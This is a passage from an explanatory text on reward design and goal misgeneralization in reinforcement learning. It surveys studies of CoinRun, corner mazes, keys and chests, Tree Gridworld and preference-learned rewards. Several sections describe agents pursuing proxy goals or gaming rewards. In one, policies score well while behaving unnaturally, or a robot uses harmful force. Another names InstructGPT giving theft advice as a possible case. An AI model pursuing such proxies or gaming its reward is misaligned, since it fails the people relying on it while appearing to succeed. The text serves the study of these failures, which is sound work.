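$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If designers set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the extra rewards total −Φ(*s*₀). This total depends only on where the agent started, so the extra rewards cannot change how policies rank. In ViZDoom, the potential could be minus the distance to the right object, and the agent would gain a little reward with each step towards it. Chaplot and colleagues decided against distance-based rewards because they wanted a method that also works where nobody can measure the distance. Learned rewards can also encourage intermediate steps, but without the guarantee that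 they leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

A wrong-target penalty does not have the form of potential-based shaping, because the agent should not be able to recover it. If designers gave the wrong object a potential of −*c*, the agent would lose γ*c* by stepping onto it and gain *c* by stepping off. Discounted by one step, that gain is worth γ*c*, which cancels the penalty. If touching the object ended the episode, its potential would have to be zero, so there would be no penalty. A fixed penalty per step is not potential-based either when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts.

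Penalties for wrong targets and wrong moves are supposed to change which behaviour is best, at least for an agent that is unsure, so they belong to the definition of the task. Shaping rewards are there to help the agent learn, and designers should be able to remove them without changing the task. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend defining shaping rewards separately from the rewards that define the task, and they found that researchers seldom do. Of the 19 self-driving papers they reviewed, 13 clearly included shaping rewards, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. They examined eight of these papers closely, and none explained which rewards were shaping and which defined the task.

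### How designers get the numbers wrong

Knox and colleagues also checked whether the penalties for crashing were large enough. They compared three trips: one where the car arrives, one where it stays parked, and one where it crashes halfway. Presumably everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. They could calculate the return of each trip using the rewards from nine papers, and in seven of these the crash scored higher than staying parked.

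They then looked for the *indifference point*, the probability *p* of arriving at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrive})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Here *G* is the return of a trip. If the three returns are 0, 1 and −*c*, the solution is *c*/(1 + *c*), the break-even point from ViZDoom. A car at this point completes *c* full trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. If trips are 10 km long, a penalty of 1 makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes every 15 km. To require a million kilometres per crash, designers would need a penalty of about 100,000.

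None of the nine reward functions came close to a human standard of safe driving. Even the strictest gave a higher reward for driving than for staying parked to a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. Road safety hardly applies to one of the nine, which was for a racing video game, but it does apply to the other eight.

Researchers use mild penalties because a new agent crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty may teach it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that the true penalty should not depend on how good the agent currently is. They suggest that designers could begin with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start the penalty low and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They did not test this, but it seems sensible, and it would also suit the ViZDoom task, where a penalty of 1 stops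 being a problem once the agent is right more than half the time. For a more general check, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, though the metric is only as reliable as the preferences that person gives.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people arrive at bad reward values. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, design a reward function in an hour.

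The task is set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the score they had to maximise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it.

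Instead, 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this function is to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode, even though each number seems plausible. Drinking earns 0.3 on almost every step, while a trip to the food risks making the agent thirsty as well as hungry, at −1 a step. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The same habit makes a step penalty of 0.1 look harmless next to a goal worth 1, although the penalty adds up to 20 over 200 steps.

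Trial and error also tied the numbers to one training setup. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different reward functions for this task and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (the correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). For example, agents given a penalty of 1 in three of the four states and a reward of 0.1 in the other did well at 0.8 and badly at 0.99.

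The participants had the same problem. Among the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier version that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm. A one-hour session on one small task is weak evidence of how often this happens in real projects, but most real tasks are harder than this one, and few come with the correct reward already written down.

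Since then, researchers have used language models for much of the trial and error. The models write reward code, receive reports on the agents trained with it and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots and finds that policies can still score well while behaving in unintended ways. Two of the researchers watched recordings of 67 policies for walking and crawling. Nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and they judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward evidently did not penalise force enough to prevent this.

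### A penalty the agent could see

A well-chosen penalty can still fail if the agent has no chance to learn from it. In GoalCycle3D, the rules penalise the mistake the partner-following agent made, and the agent could see each penalty as it happened.

The order of the spheres is circular, and the agent may follow it in either direction. The first sphere it enters always earns 1. After a wrong sphere, the agent continues as if that sphere had been its first. With five spheres, a randomly chosen order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The agent has a memory that lasts through the episode and, unlike the CoinRun agent, receives its past reward as an input, so it could in principle notice a penalty and change course without retraining.

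In training, the partner was a scripted expert that disappeared at random moments. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to spheres, not for staying near the expert. But Bhoopchand and colleagues also trained the network to predict the expert's position so that it would pay attention to the expert.

An agent trained in a small, flat world with four spheres first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route after the expert had gone. Finally, it learned to do without the expert by trying out spheres and working out the order from the results, and it then completed the circuit more efficiently than the expert did. The rewards and penalties were therefore informative enough for an agent to learn from. The agent that later followed misleading partners was trained differently, in worlds that became larger and more difficult whenever it mastered the current ones. Agents trained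 this way did not learn to do without the expert, presumably because following the expert remained the easier way to score.

Shah and colleagues tested this agent in new worlds 32 metres square, with obstacles and five spheres. They ran 100 episodes with each of three partners: the expert, one that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The partner now stayed for the whole episode. Ideally, the agent would have followed the anti-expert to the first two spheres, then started exploring after being penalised at the second. Instead it kept following and scored far below a random policy.

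Bhoopchand and colleagues had already seen the agent repeat a wrong route from memory after the partner that had shown it the route disappeared, taking the penalties again. They also found a neuron in the network that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward the sphere gave. This fits the behaviour but doesn't prove that the network ignored the reward, because other neurons may have tracked it.

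A larger penalty, even 10, would probably have produced the same agent. If an event happens on average *f* times per episode and subtracts *c* points each time, it lowers the average return by *fc*, so when *f* is zero, the size of *c* makes no difference. The agent must have received many penalties early in training, before it could follow anyone. But the expert always knew the correct order, so the agent almost never lost points because it followed a partner. The network was frozen during the test, and the agent had never learned to treat an input reward of −1 as a reason to leave its partner.

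Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different goals. Noise alone may not be enough, since their agent still succeeded when half of the expert's movements were random, because the expert still visited the spheres in the right order. To learn when to stop following, the agent would need partners that lead it to wrong spheres often enough in training for the penalties to affect what it learns.

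## Arranging levels so that target and proxy first agree and then diverge

The partner-following agent rarely saw a misleading partner in training. Researchers who study goal misgeneralization create such gaps deliberately by leaving out levels where the target and the proxy require different behaviour. They can then add some of these levels back and see how many it takes to change what the agent learns.

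### Two proposals from 2019

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger proposed training an agent where several simple goals explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those goals lead to different behavior. Later that month, he wrote that a good environment should contain many proxies that training can barely separate from the true goal, and should be natural enough that nobody could attribute the result to an artificial setup. But researchers must also be able to guess the likely proxies to build levels that separate them. These requirements conflict to some extent. A rich world like Minecraft contains more natural proxies than anyone could list, while a small maze contains so little that a researcher can list most of its proxies.

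In Hubinger's example, an agent learns to reach the end of small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and is then tested in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. If it finds its way to the arrow, it has kept its skill but learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues adapted the idea, but made an object (the cheese) the target and a place (the corner) the proxy. Their agents went to the corner. An agent with the same tendency to go to a place would have passed Hubinger's version, so a pass may only show that the designers' goal matched what the agent was already inclined to learn.

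Hubinger also described two ways a proxy and a target can become linked, using the example of a robot that earns reward for a clean room. In the *side-effect* case, pursuing the proxy brings about the target. Sweeping makes the room cleaner, so the robot may learn to sweep as often as possible. In the *instrumental* case, pursuing the target brings about the proxy. The robot may learn to aim for a full dustpan, and cleaning the room is the best way to fill it. This example is debatable, since moving dirt into the pan also cleans the room. Hubinger expected researchers to see the side-effect case first, because the instrumental case requires an agent that can plan.

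Barnett's maze of keys and chests, from the same month, is a side-effect case because an agent that collects keys will open the chests it runs into on the way. Barnett proposed training with few keys and many chests, then testing with many keys and few chests. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which served people well when food was scarce. He also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one that collects keys and one that opens chests, each as efficiently as possible.

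Langosco and colleagues call key collection an instrumental goal because keys are a means to opening chests. Hubinger uses "instrumental" differently, for cases where the target is a means to the proxy. In CoinRun and the corner maze, neither the target nor the proxy causes the other, and they occur together only because the level generator places them together. None of the games below tests Hubinger's instrumental case.

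### Which levels count as distinguishing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turned the idea of goals agreeing and diverging into a definition. As before, *R* is the intended goal, *R̃* is the proxy goal, and *V* is the expected return of a policy π in a level θ. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the target:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

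Training in such a level cannot discourage an agent from maximizing its proxy return. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a target return more than *C* below the maximum possible.

In their gridworld version of the corner maze, the maze is 13 squares wide and 13 high, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse has 128 steps to reach the cheese for a reward of 1. The proxy goal instead gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest route achieves both goals, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there, which satisfies the proxy goal but earns no reward for reaching the cheese.

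Another mouse could visit the corner and then fetch the cheese. This behavior satisfies the proxy equally well and takes only a little longer, so training in the level would hardly discourage it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing because the definition requires only that some proxy-pursuing policy does badly.

If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese lies. This happens in about 7% of the mazes with randomly placed cheese, so a training set meant to have 10% distinguishing mazes has about 9.3%.

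If the cheese is *d* steps away, the best possible return is γ^(*d*−1), where γ is 0.999. This return is 0.98 at 20 steps and 0.88 at the limit of 128. A mouse that waits in the corner therefore loses at least 0.88 in every distinguishing maze, so *C* can be any number below 0.88.

The last part of the definition describes how the mix of levels changes from training to deployment. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are *C*-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

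### How a proxy can survive training

Training rarely finds the best policy. Suppose it stops at one whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, at least one policy within that margin will, in deployment, pursue the proxy perfectly and fall more than β*C* short of the best return for the target.

The proof constructs such a policy. In every level, it does what is best for the proxy, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that costs more than *C* of the intended return. In training, it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others:

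$$\text{training loss}\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1\;=\;\alpha\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

In deployment, the costly levels are common:

$$\text{deployment loss}\;>\;(1-\beta)\cdot 0+\beta\cdot C\;=\;\beta C$$

If 1% of training mazes distinguish the target from the proxy, a mouse that waits in the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return may therefore leave this policy in place. If every maze in deployment distinguishes the two, the same mouse loses at least 0.88, nearly all of the available return.

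The theorem shows only that training can end this way. Many policies lie within the margin, including ones that pursue the cheese, and the theorem does not determine which of them a given algorithm will find.

By the same arithmetic, the corner mouse loses at least 0.88α in training, so a margin of 0.02 rules it out once more than about 2.3% of mazes are distinguishing. A mouse with a partial fault can stay within the margin at higher percentages. When 10% of mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that ignores the cheese in one in five of them loses at most 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw partial faults when they tested agents in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels usually reached the cheese in more positions, but some agents still missed it in certain positions.

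Longer training should shrink the margin. The researchers tested this in a second gridworld, where the cheese lies on a dish in most training mazes and reaching either one ends the episode. When the cheese and dish were apart in 0.1% of the mazes, agents still went for the dish after 200 million steps, but further training gradually corrected them. When the share was smaller, extra training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps did not fix the problem.

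### What a larger penalty changes

Designers could try to increase the loss from pursuing the proxy by adding a wrong-target penalty that subtracts *P* from the mouse's reward when it arrives at an empty corner. In a distinguishing maze, the corner mouse now loses up to 1 + *P*, because it misses the cheese and also receives the penalty. Its average loss in training is up to α(1 + *P*). With α at 1% and a penalty of 9, that is about 0.1 instead of 0.01, which is well outside a margin of 0.02.

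But returns now run from −*P* to 1, and Theorem 1 requires them to lie between 0 and 1. To apply it, add *P* to every return and divide by 1 + *P*. The mouse's loss shrinks back to at most α, and the margin shrinks as well, so the condition under which the proxy can survive becomes

$$\alpha\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1+P}$$

If training still stops within 0.02 of the best return, the right-hand side is 0.002, and a 1% share of distinguishing mazes exceeds it. If the training error instead grows in proportion to the range of returns, ε becomes 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.02 again, so the penalty doesn't help.

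Which of these happens depends on the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues used reward normalization, which divides rewards by a running measure of how much they vary. That would cancel the effect of making every reward ten times larger. A rare penalty widens the range of rewards more than it raises their typical variation, so some of its effect would probably survive. It would also make returns noisier and perhaps harder to learn from. None of the experiments below tested this by varying a penalty. Adding levels that distinguish the target from the proxy is safer, because the agent then loses more reward by following the proxy, while the range of rewards stays the same.

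### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents in CoinRun, each for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and varied the share of levels with the coin at a random reachable place instead of at the far right. They measured capability by counting how often each agent died or got stuck in levels like those it had trained on. To check the agent's goal, they put the coin in random places and counted how often the agent reached the end of the level without getting it.

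Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in 2% of levels (about 2,000) ran past the coin in these tests far less often than agents trained only with the coin at the far right. Increasing that percentage reduced the failure further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. To estimate how often, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and measured how often an agent passed through it. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, which suggests that seeing the coin influenced them somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm and a network with memory, and found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins. Both groups agree that the agent mostly runs past the coin, but they disagree on whether it ignores the coin entirely.

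Shah and colleagues also tried placing coins at random between a chosen starting point and the end of the level, in steps of 10% of the level's length. Agents trained with coins in the last 20% learned to collect coins anywhere. That range allowed three positions, so about two-thirds of the training levels had a coin slightly before the end. Langosco and colleagues had also succeeded with fewer unusual levels and larger changes.

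### Cheese in a growing corner

Small changes worked much less well in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the exact corner was no longer a perfect proxy.

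Theorem 1 does not explain this if the proxy is still the exact corner. Once the region covers more than a few squares, most training mazes have the cheese outside the corner, so α is high. But the agent can switch to the slightly different proxy of going towards the corner and then taking any cheese nearby. If this adds ten steps to its route, discounting reduces its return by only 1%. A level is distinguishing only with respect to a particular proxy, so mazes that are strong evidence against "go to the exact corner" may be very weak evidence against "search near the corner".

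The same weakness should have appeared in CoinRun, where an agent could learn to run right and pick up the coin once it is close. It probably caused no trouble there because a character running from left to right comes near almost everything in the level, so this policy also collects coins in the middle. A mouse heading for a corner may never come near cheese on the other side of the maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the levels that separate target from proxy both rare and only slightly different from the others. In most of their training mazes the cheese was exactly in the corner, and in the rest it was somewhere in a square region around the corner. Ordinary training did badly at every region size they tried. Training methods that seek out levels where the agent falls far short sometimes succeeded with the same mazes.

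### More keys than chests

For Barnett's game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them under the same rules and reward in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, agents regularly went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although they could use only half the keys. The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

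Keys are also more frequent than rewards. An agent picks up a key before it can open a chest, so collecting keys gives it more regular signs of progress than opening chests does. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason agents learned to collect keys.

Measuring how badly an agent has done is harder here than in the corner maze, because a good agent also collects keys and sometimes picks up two before going to a chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore calculated the best possible return for each level. Their mazes contain either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent can open at most three chests. There are 6 orders for the scarce objects, 720 ways to choose and order three of the plentiful ones, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the agent always has a key when it needs one. A program checks all 6 × 720 × 5 = 21,600 sequences. The best return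 provides the comparison that Barnett wanted from a hand-written chest-opening agent.

The reward only weakly discourages collecting surplus keys. If an agent spends 40 extra steps on keys before opening its three chests, discounting lowers its return by about 4%. It loses the reward for a whole chest only if it runs out of its 128 steps. In a maze with surplus keys, an observer can therefore clearly see which of the two goals the agent is pursuing, but the small difference in return does little to correct the agent during training. The agent has the information it needs to avoid surplus keys, since it sees the whole maze, including the remaining keys and chests and the keys it is carrying.

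### When the agent's own behaviour separates the goals

In these games, the level generator determines whether target and proxy diverge. In Monster Gridworld, whether they diverge depends on the episode's length, because shields are useful only until the agent has destroyed the monsters. Each episode starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 grid.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. They trained ten agents for each length, for at least 3 billion steps, and dropped the best and worst of each ten. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, but they pursued the proxy only partly, collecting fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

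The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The 100-step episodes included enough time without monsters to correct the proxy, although the starting layouts were no more varied than before.

Tree Gridworld has no separate test, and the agent learns continuously in a world that never resets. It earns 1 for each tree it chops, on a grid with up to ten trees. The chance of a new tree appearing at each step depends on how many are left. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, it is about 22% with five trees, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. If the agent leaves the last tree standing, it can expect another after about 12 steps, but if it chops that tree, it may wait a million steps.

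At first, the agent is so clumsy that chopping faster always brings more reward, so its experience fits both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The two goals diverge once it becomes skilled enough to chop trees faster than they regrow. It then clears nearly all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the world it is learning in, and its reward falls to almost zero for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave trees standing, usually between six and nine. In a version where trees could not regrow once all were gone, the agent still clears them, and further training does not help it recover.

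### How many distinguishing levels are enough

The 2022 result from CoinRun suggested that a small amount of variety helps a lot. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined this more closely in three gridworlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They used ordinary training on randomly sampled levels, then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. The agents that failed these tests did well in non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy goal, so they did not fail for lack of skill.

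| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that largely prevented the failure | Smaller shares tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Move right | 2% | 0% only |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | 0% and 0.001% upwards |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% | 0% and 0.001% upwards |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | 0% and 0.001% upwards |

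The two results are compatible. Langosco and colleagues tested no shares between 0% and 2%, so an even smaller share might have been enough in CoinRun. They also found that shares above 2% helped further, so some failure remained at 2%. The CoinRun agents learned from colour images, while the gridworld agents learned from simplified grids. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used a learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, one-tenth as large. Since both groups trained for 200 million steps in most of their experiments, the gridworld agents may have ended further from the best return, which by Theorem 1 would make a proxy easier to keep.

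The number of distinguishing levels cannot explain the difference. Based on the settings Abdel Sadek and colleagues report, an ordinary training run in the corner maze used roughly 1.5 million mazes, so 1% was about 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The mouse still went to the corner, even though CoinRun used only about 2,000 levels with moved coins.

The dish result depended heavily on how the agent saw the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network six identical grids showing where the dish was and only one showing the cheese, to encourage it to go for the dish. With one grid for each, ordinary training was fairly resistant to the failure even when distinguishing levels were very rare. No fixed percentage of distinguishing levels will therefore be safe in every environment. A designer who has found a sufficient percentage for one game would have to measure it again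 after changing the proxy, the network's input or the length of training.

### The objection that the result is built in

If every training level rewards reaching the coin and reaching the far right equally, the agent has no evidence about which goal its designers intended, so it seems unfair to call choosing the far right a failure.

In his 2019 proposal, Hubinger wrote that if researchers deliberately make two reward functions match on all the training data, they should not be surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. He thought this setup already captured a good part of the problem, but he wanted to see the same failure where nobody had constructed the match. Rohin Shah, who had sketched a similar experiment, agreed that identical rewards are not very interesting in themselves. Shah wanted a more realistic environment, partly to convince other machine learning researchers. He also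 thought there were so many possible goals that ordinary training would almost inevitably produce a wrong one, so he was less interested in finding out which one.

The CoinRun agent made no mistake in reasoning, as the objection says. But researchers run the test to find out whether a correct reward function and an excellent training record are enough to produce the intended goal, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the agent is to blame. The result was also only partly built into the experiment. Langosco and colleagues made the two goals equivalent in training, but they did not decide which one the agents would learn, and agents trained from different random starting points learned the same one.

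A stronger reply is that agents also learn proxies that reduce their reward during training. The corner mouse ignored the cheese even after thousands of mazes in which doing so lost it the whole reward. In Monster Gridworld, agents trained on 25-step episodes had received reward for eating apples and never for picking up a shield. Training included evidence for the intended goal, but following the proxy lost too little reward for training to remove it. A sceptic can correctly answer that researchers chose the 1% share and the 25 steps, and nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real task.

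Cases that nobody designed help with this, such as the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres. Shah and colleagues also collected examples from medical imaging. One classifier was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and another was more likely to predict pneumonia if an X-ray came from a hospital with sicker patients. The proxies were already in the data. These examples are weaker evidence about goals, however, because a classifier only labels images. As Langosco and colleagues point out, it is hard to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal in such systems.

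Shah and colleagues' other candidate is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, perhaps because it had learned to be informative from mostly innocent training questions. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers in training to put helpfulness first. Shah and colleagues leave open whether these raters preferred answers like this one, in which case the fault was in the reward.

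They also concede that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely such failures are in practice. They suggest taking features that stayed constant during training, changing each one in a test, and counting how many changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal. Brown and Young's study, with its more than 100 training histories, comes closer to this than the early demonstrations, but Brown and Young also chose the colours, shapes and mazes themselves.

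## Testing a reward learned from demonstrations or preferences

In the corner mazes, the reward function was correct, but the mouse learned the wrong goal. When designers fit the reward function to human data instead of writing it, the function itself can reward the proxy. A mouse that heads for an empty corner may then earn the highest possible reward. Moving the cheese would expose the wrong behaviour, but it would not show whether the fault lay in the reward function or in what the mouse learned from it.

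### From clips to a reward function

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without giving them the score. An expert first played each game for a few episodes, and the agent learned to imitate the recordings. The agent then played on its own while a program cut its play into clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each. For each pair of clips, an annotator chose the one closer to the intended goal, called them equally good, or marked them as incomparable. The program discarded the incomparable pairs.

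A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices. It takes the current picture *o* and outputs a reward r̂(*o*). Ibarz and colleagues assume that the annotator tends to prefer whichever clip has the larger total reward. If R̂(σ) is the sum of r̂ over all the pictures in clip σ, the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)\right)}}$$

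This is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. Two clips with equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotator's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log P(\text{chosen clip}\succ\text{other clip})$$

A verdict of "equally good" counts as half a choice each way.

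The agent then trains on r̂, the annotator compares clips of its new behaviour, and the reward model trains again. Ibarz and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times, over 50 million steps. Their schedule with the most comparisons used 6,800, so the annotator judged less than 1% of the agent's play. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more game points. This was cheaper than hiring people and let the researchers check the learned reward against the true one.

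Designers can also work from demonstrations alone. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available.

### What the corner mazes leave open

Suppose an annotator compares clips from mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, and prefers clips in which the mouse reaches the cheese. One candidate reward function gives 10 for reaching the cheese and another gives 10 for reaching the corner. Both give each clip the same total reward, so the formula assigns each of the annotator's choices the same probability under either function, and the losses are identical. A mixture that gives 5 for the cheese and 5 for the corner fits equally well. More comparisons from the same mazes would not distinguish between these reward functions.

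Including a few unusual mazes may not help much either. If the cheese were away from the corner in 1% of mazes, about 135 of 6,800 comparisons would include a clip from one of them. Of those, only comparisons in which the mouse reached the cheese or the empty corner within the clip's 25 steps would be evidence for one reward function over the other.

Demonstrations can also fit more than one reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for this. *Representational unidentifiability* concerns the way rewards are written down. For example, doubling every reward or adding the same amount in every state leaves behaviour unchanged. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward function, which fits anything an agent does because it makes every behaviour equally good. *Experimental unidentifiability*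 is more serious. It occurs when two reward functions fit all the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, as with the cheese and the corner.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in Amin and Singh's setting because their agents act forever. In a maze where reaching the cheese ends the episode, a mouse that received an extra 1 on every step would collect more reward by avoiding cheese worth 10. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal such a constant because it adds the same amount to both totals. Ibarz and colleagues' agents had no incentive to delay the end of an episode, because the researchers hid the ends of episodes and each game ran as one continuous episode.

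New environments can remove experimental unidentifiability. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a gridworld always takes the shortest path to square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps square *y*, which lies on the way, gives a smaller reward too. With different walls, the agent chooses *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4. This shows that *y* must be rewarding, and the distances give some idea of how much.

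If an experimenter could make any action lead to any state, the number of experiments needed to infer an agent's reward would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. For each remaining state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. It adjusts the odds until the agent is roughly indifferent, which fixes that state's reward relative to the other two.

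Real experimenters have less control over the environment, so Amin and Singh also ran a test in which they could only place walls. In simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 at best for 25 randomly generated mazes.

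Rearranging the walls can't show whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or the corner, because both goals lead to the same square as long as the cheese is in the corner. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to move the cheese.

### When means are rewarded as ends

A proxy can also get into the reward because people choose some things only as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of someone who picks vegetables over ice cream, either because she likes vegetables or because she dislikes them but wants to stay healthy. Similarly, an annotator may prefer a clip in which the mouse has got close to the cheese to one in which it has wandered off, although neither mouse has reached it. The logistic formula treats this preference as evidence that being close is rewarding in itself.

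Marklund and colleagues suggest that people compare the reward in a clip plus the *value* of its last state, *V*\*. The value is the future reward that the best policy can expect from that state, relative to its long-run average. They show what goes wrong with an example that has only three states:

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Reaches the intermediate state with a small probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
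| Intermediate | −1 | Reaches the goal | Remains |
| Goal | *M* | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The best policy always moves. Its average reward per step is ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is 0.19 if *M* is 20 and ε is 0.01. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 on every step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it gives *M*/20, or 1, instead of −1. An agent that stays there collects 1 per step. An agent that keeps moving collects 21 on each trip through the intermediate state and the goal, but then waits about 100 steps in the common state for its next chance, so it averages only 0.21 per step. Training on the learned reward therefore leaves the agent in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step. With a learned reward of *M*/20, this happens whenever ε is below 1/19.

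Marklund and colleagues call the mixing of reward and value *conflation*. A learned reward r̂ conflates the true reward *r* with *V*\* if

$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

for some positive *c*, some constant *k* and some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants only allow for different units, and β is the degree of conflation. In the example, the intermediate state is worth 18.6 more than the common state and the goal is worth 19.8 more. Because the intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal, a β of a little over 6% is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation will do so if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. They also show that if people compare single moves by value alone, the standard method learns *V*\* itself.

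Potential-based shaping would not cause this problem, because it rewards only changes in value and an agent that stays put gains nothing. With the learned reward, the agent receives the value again on every step.

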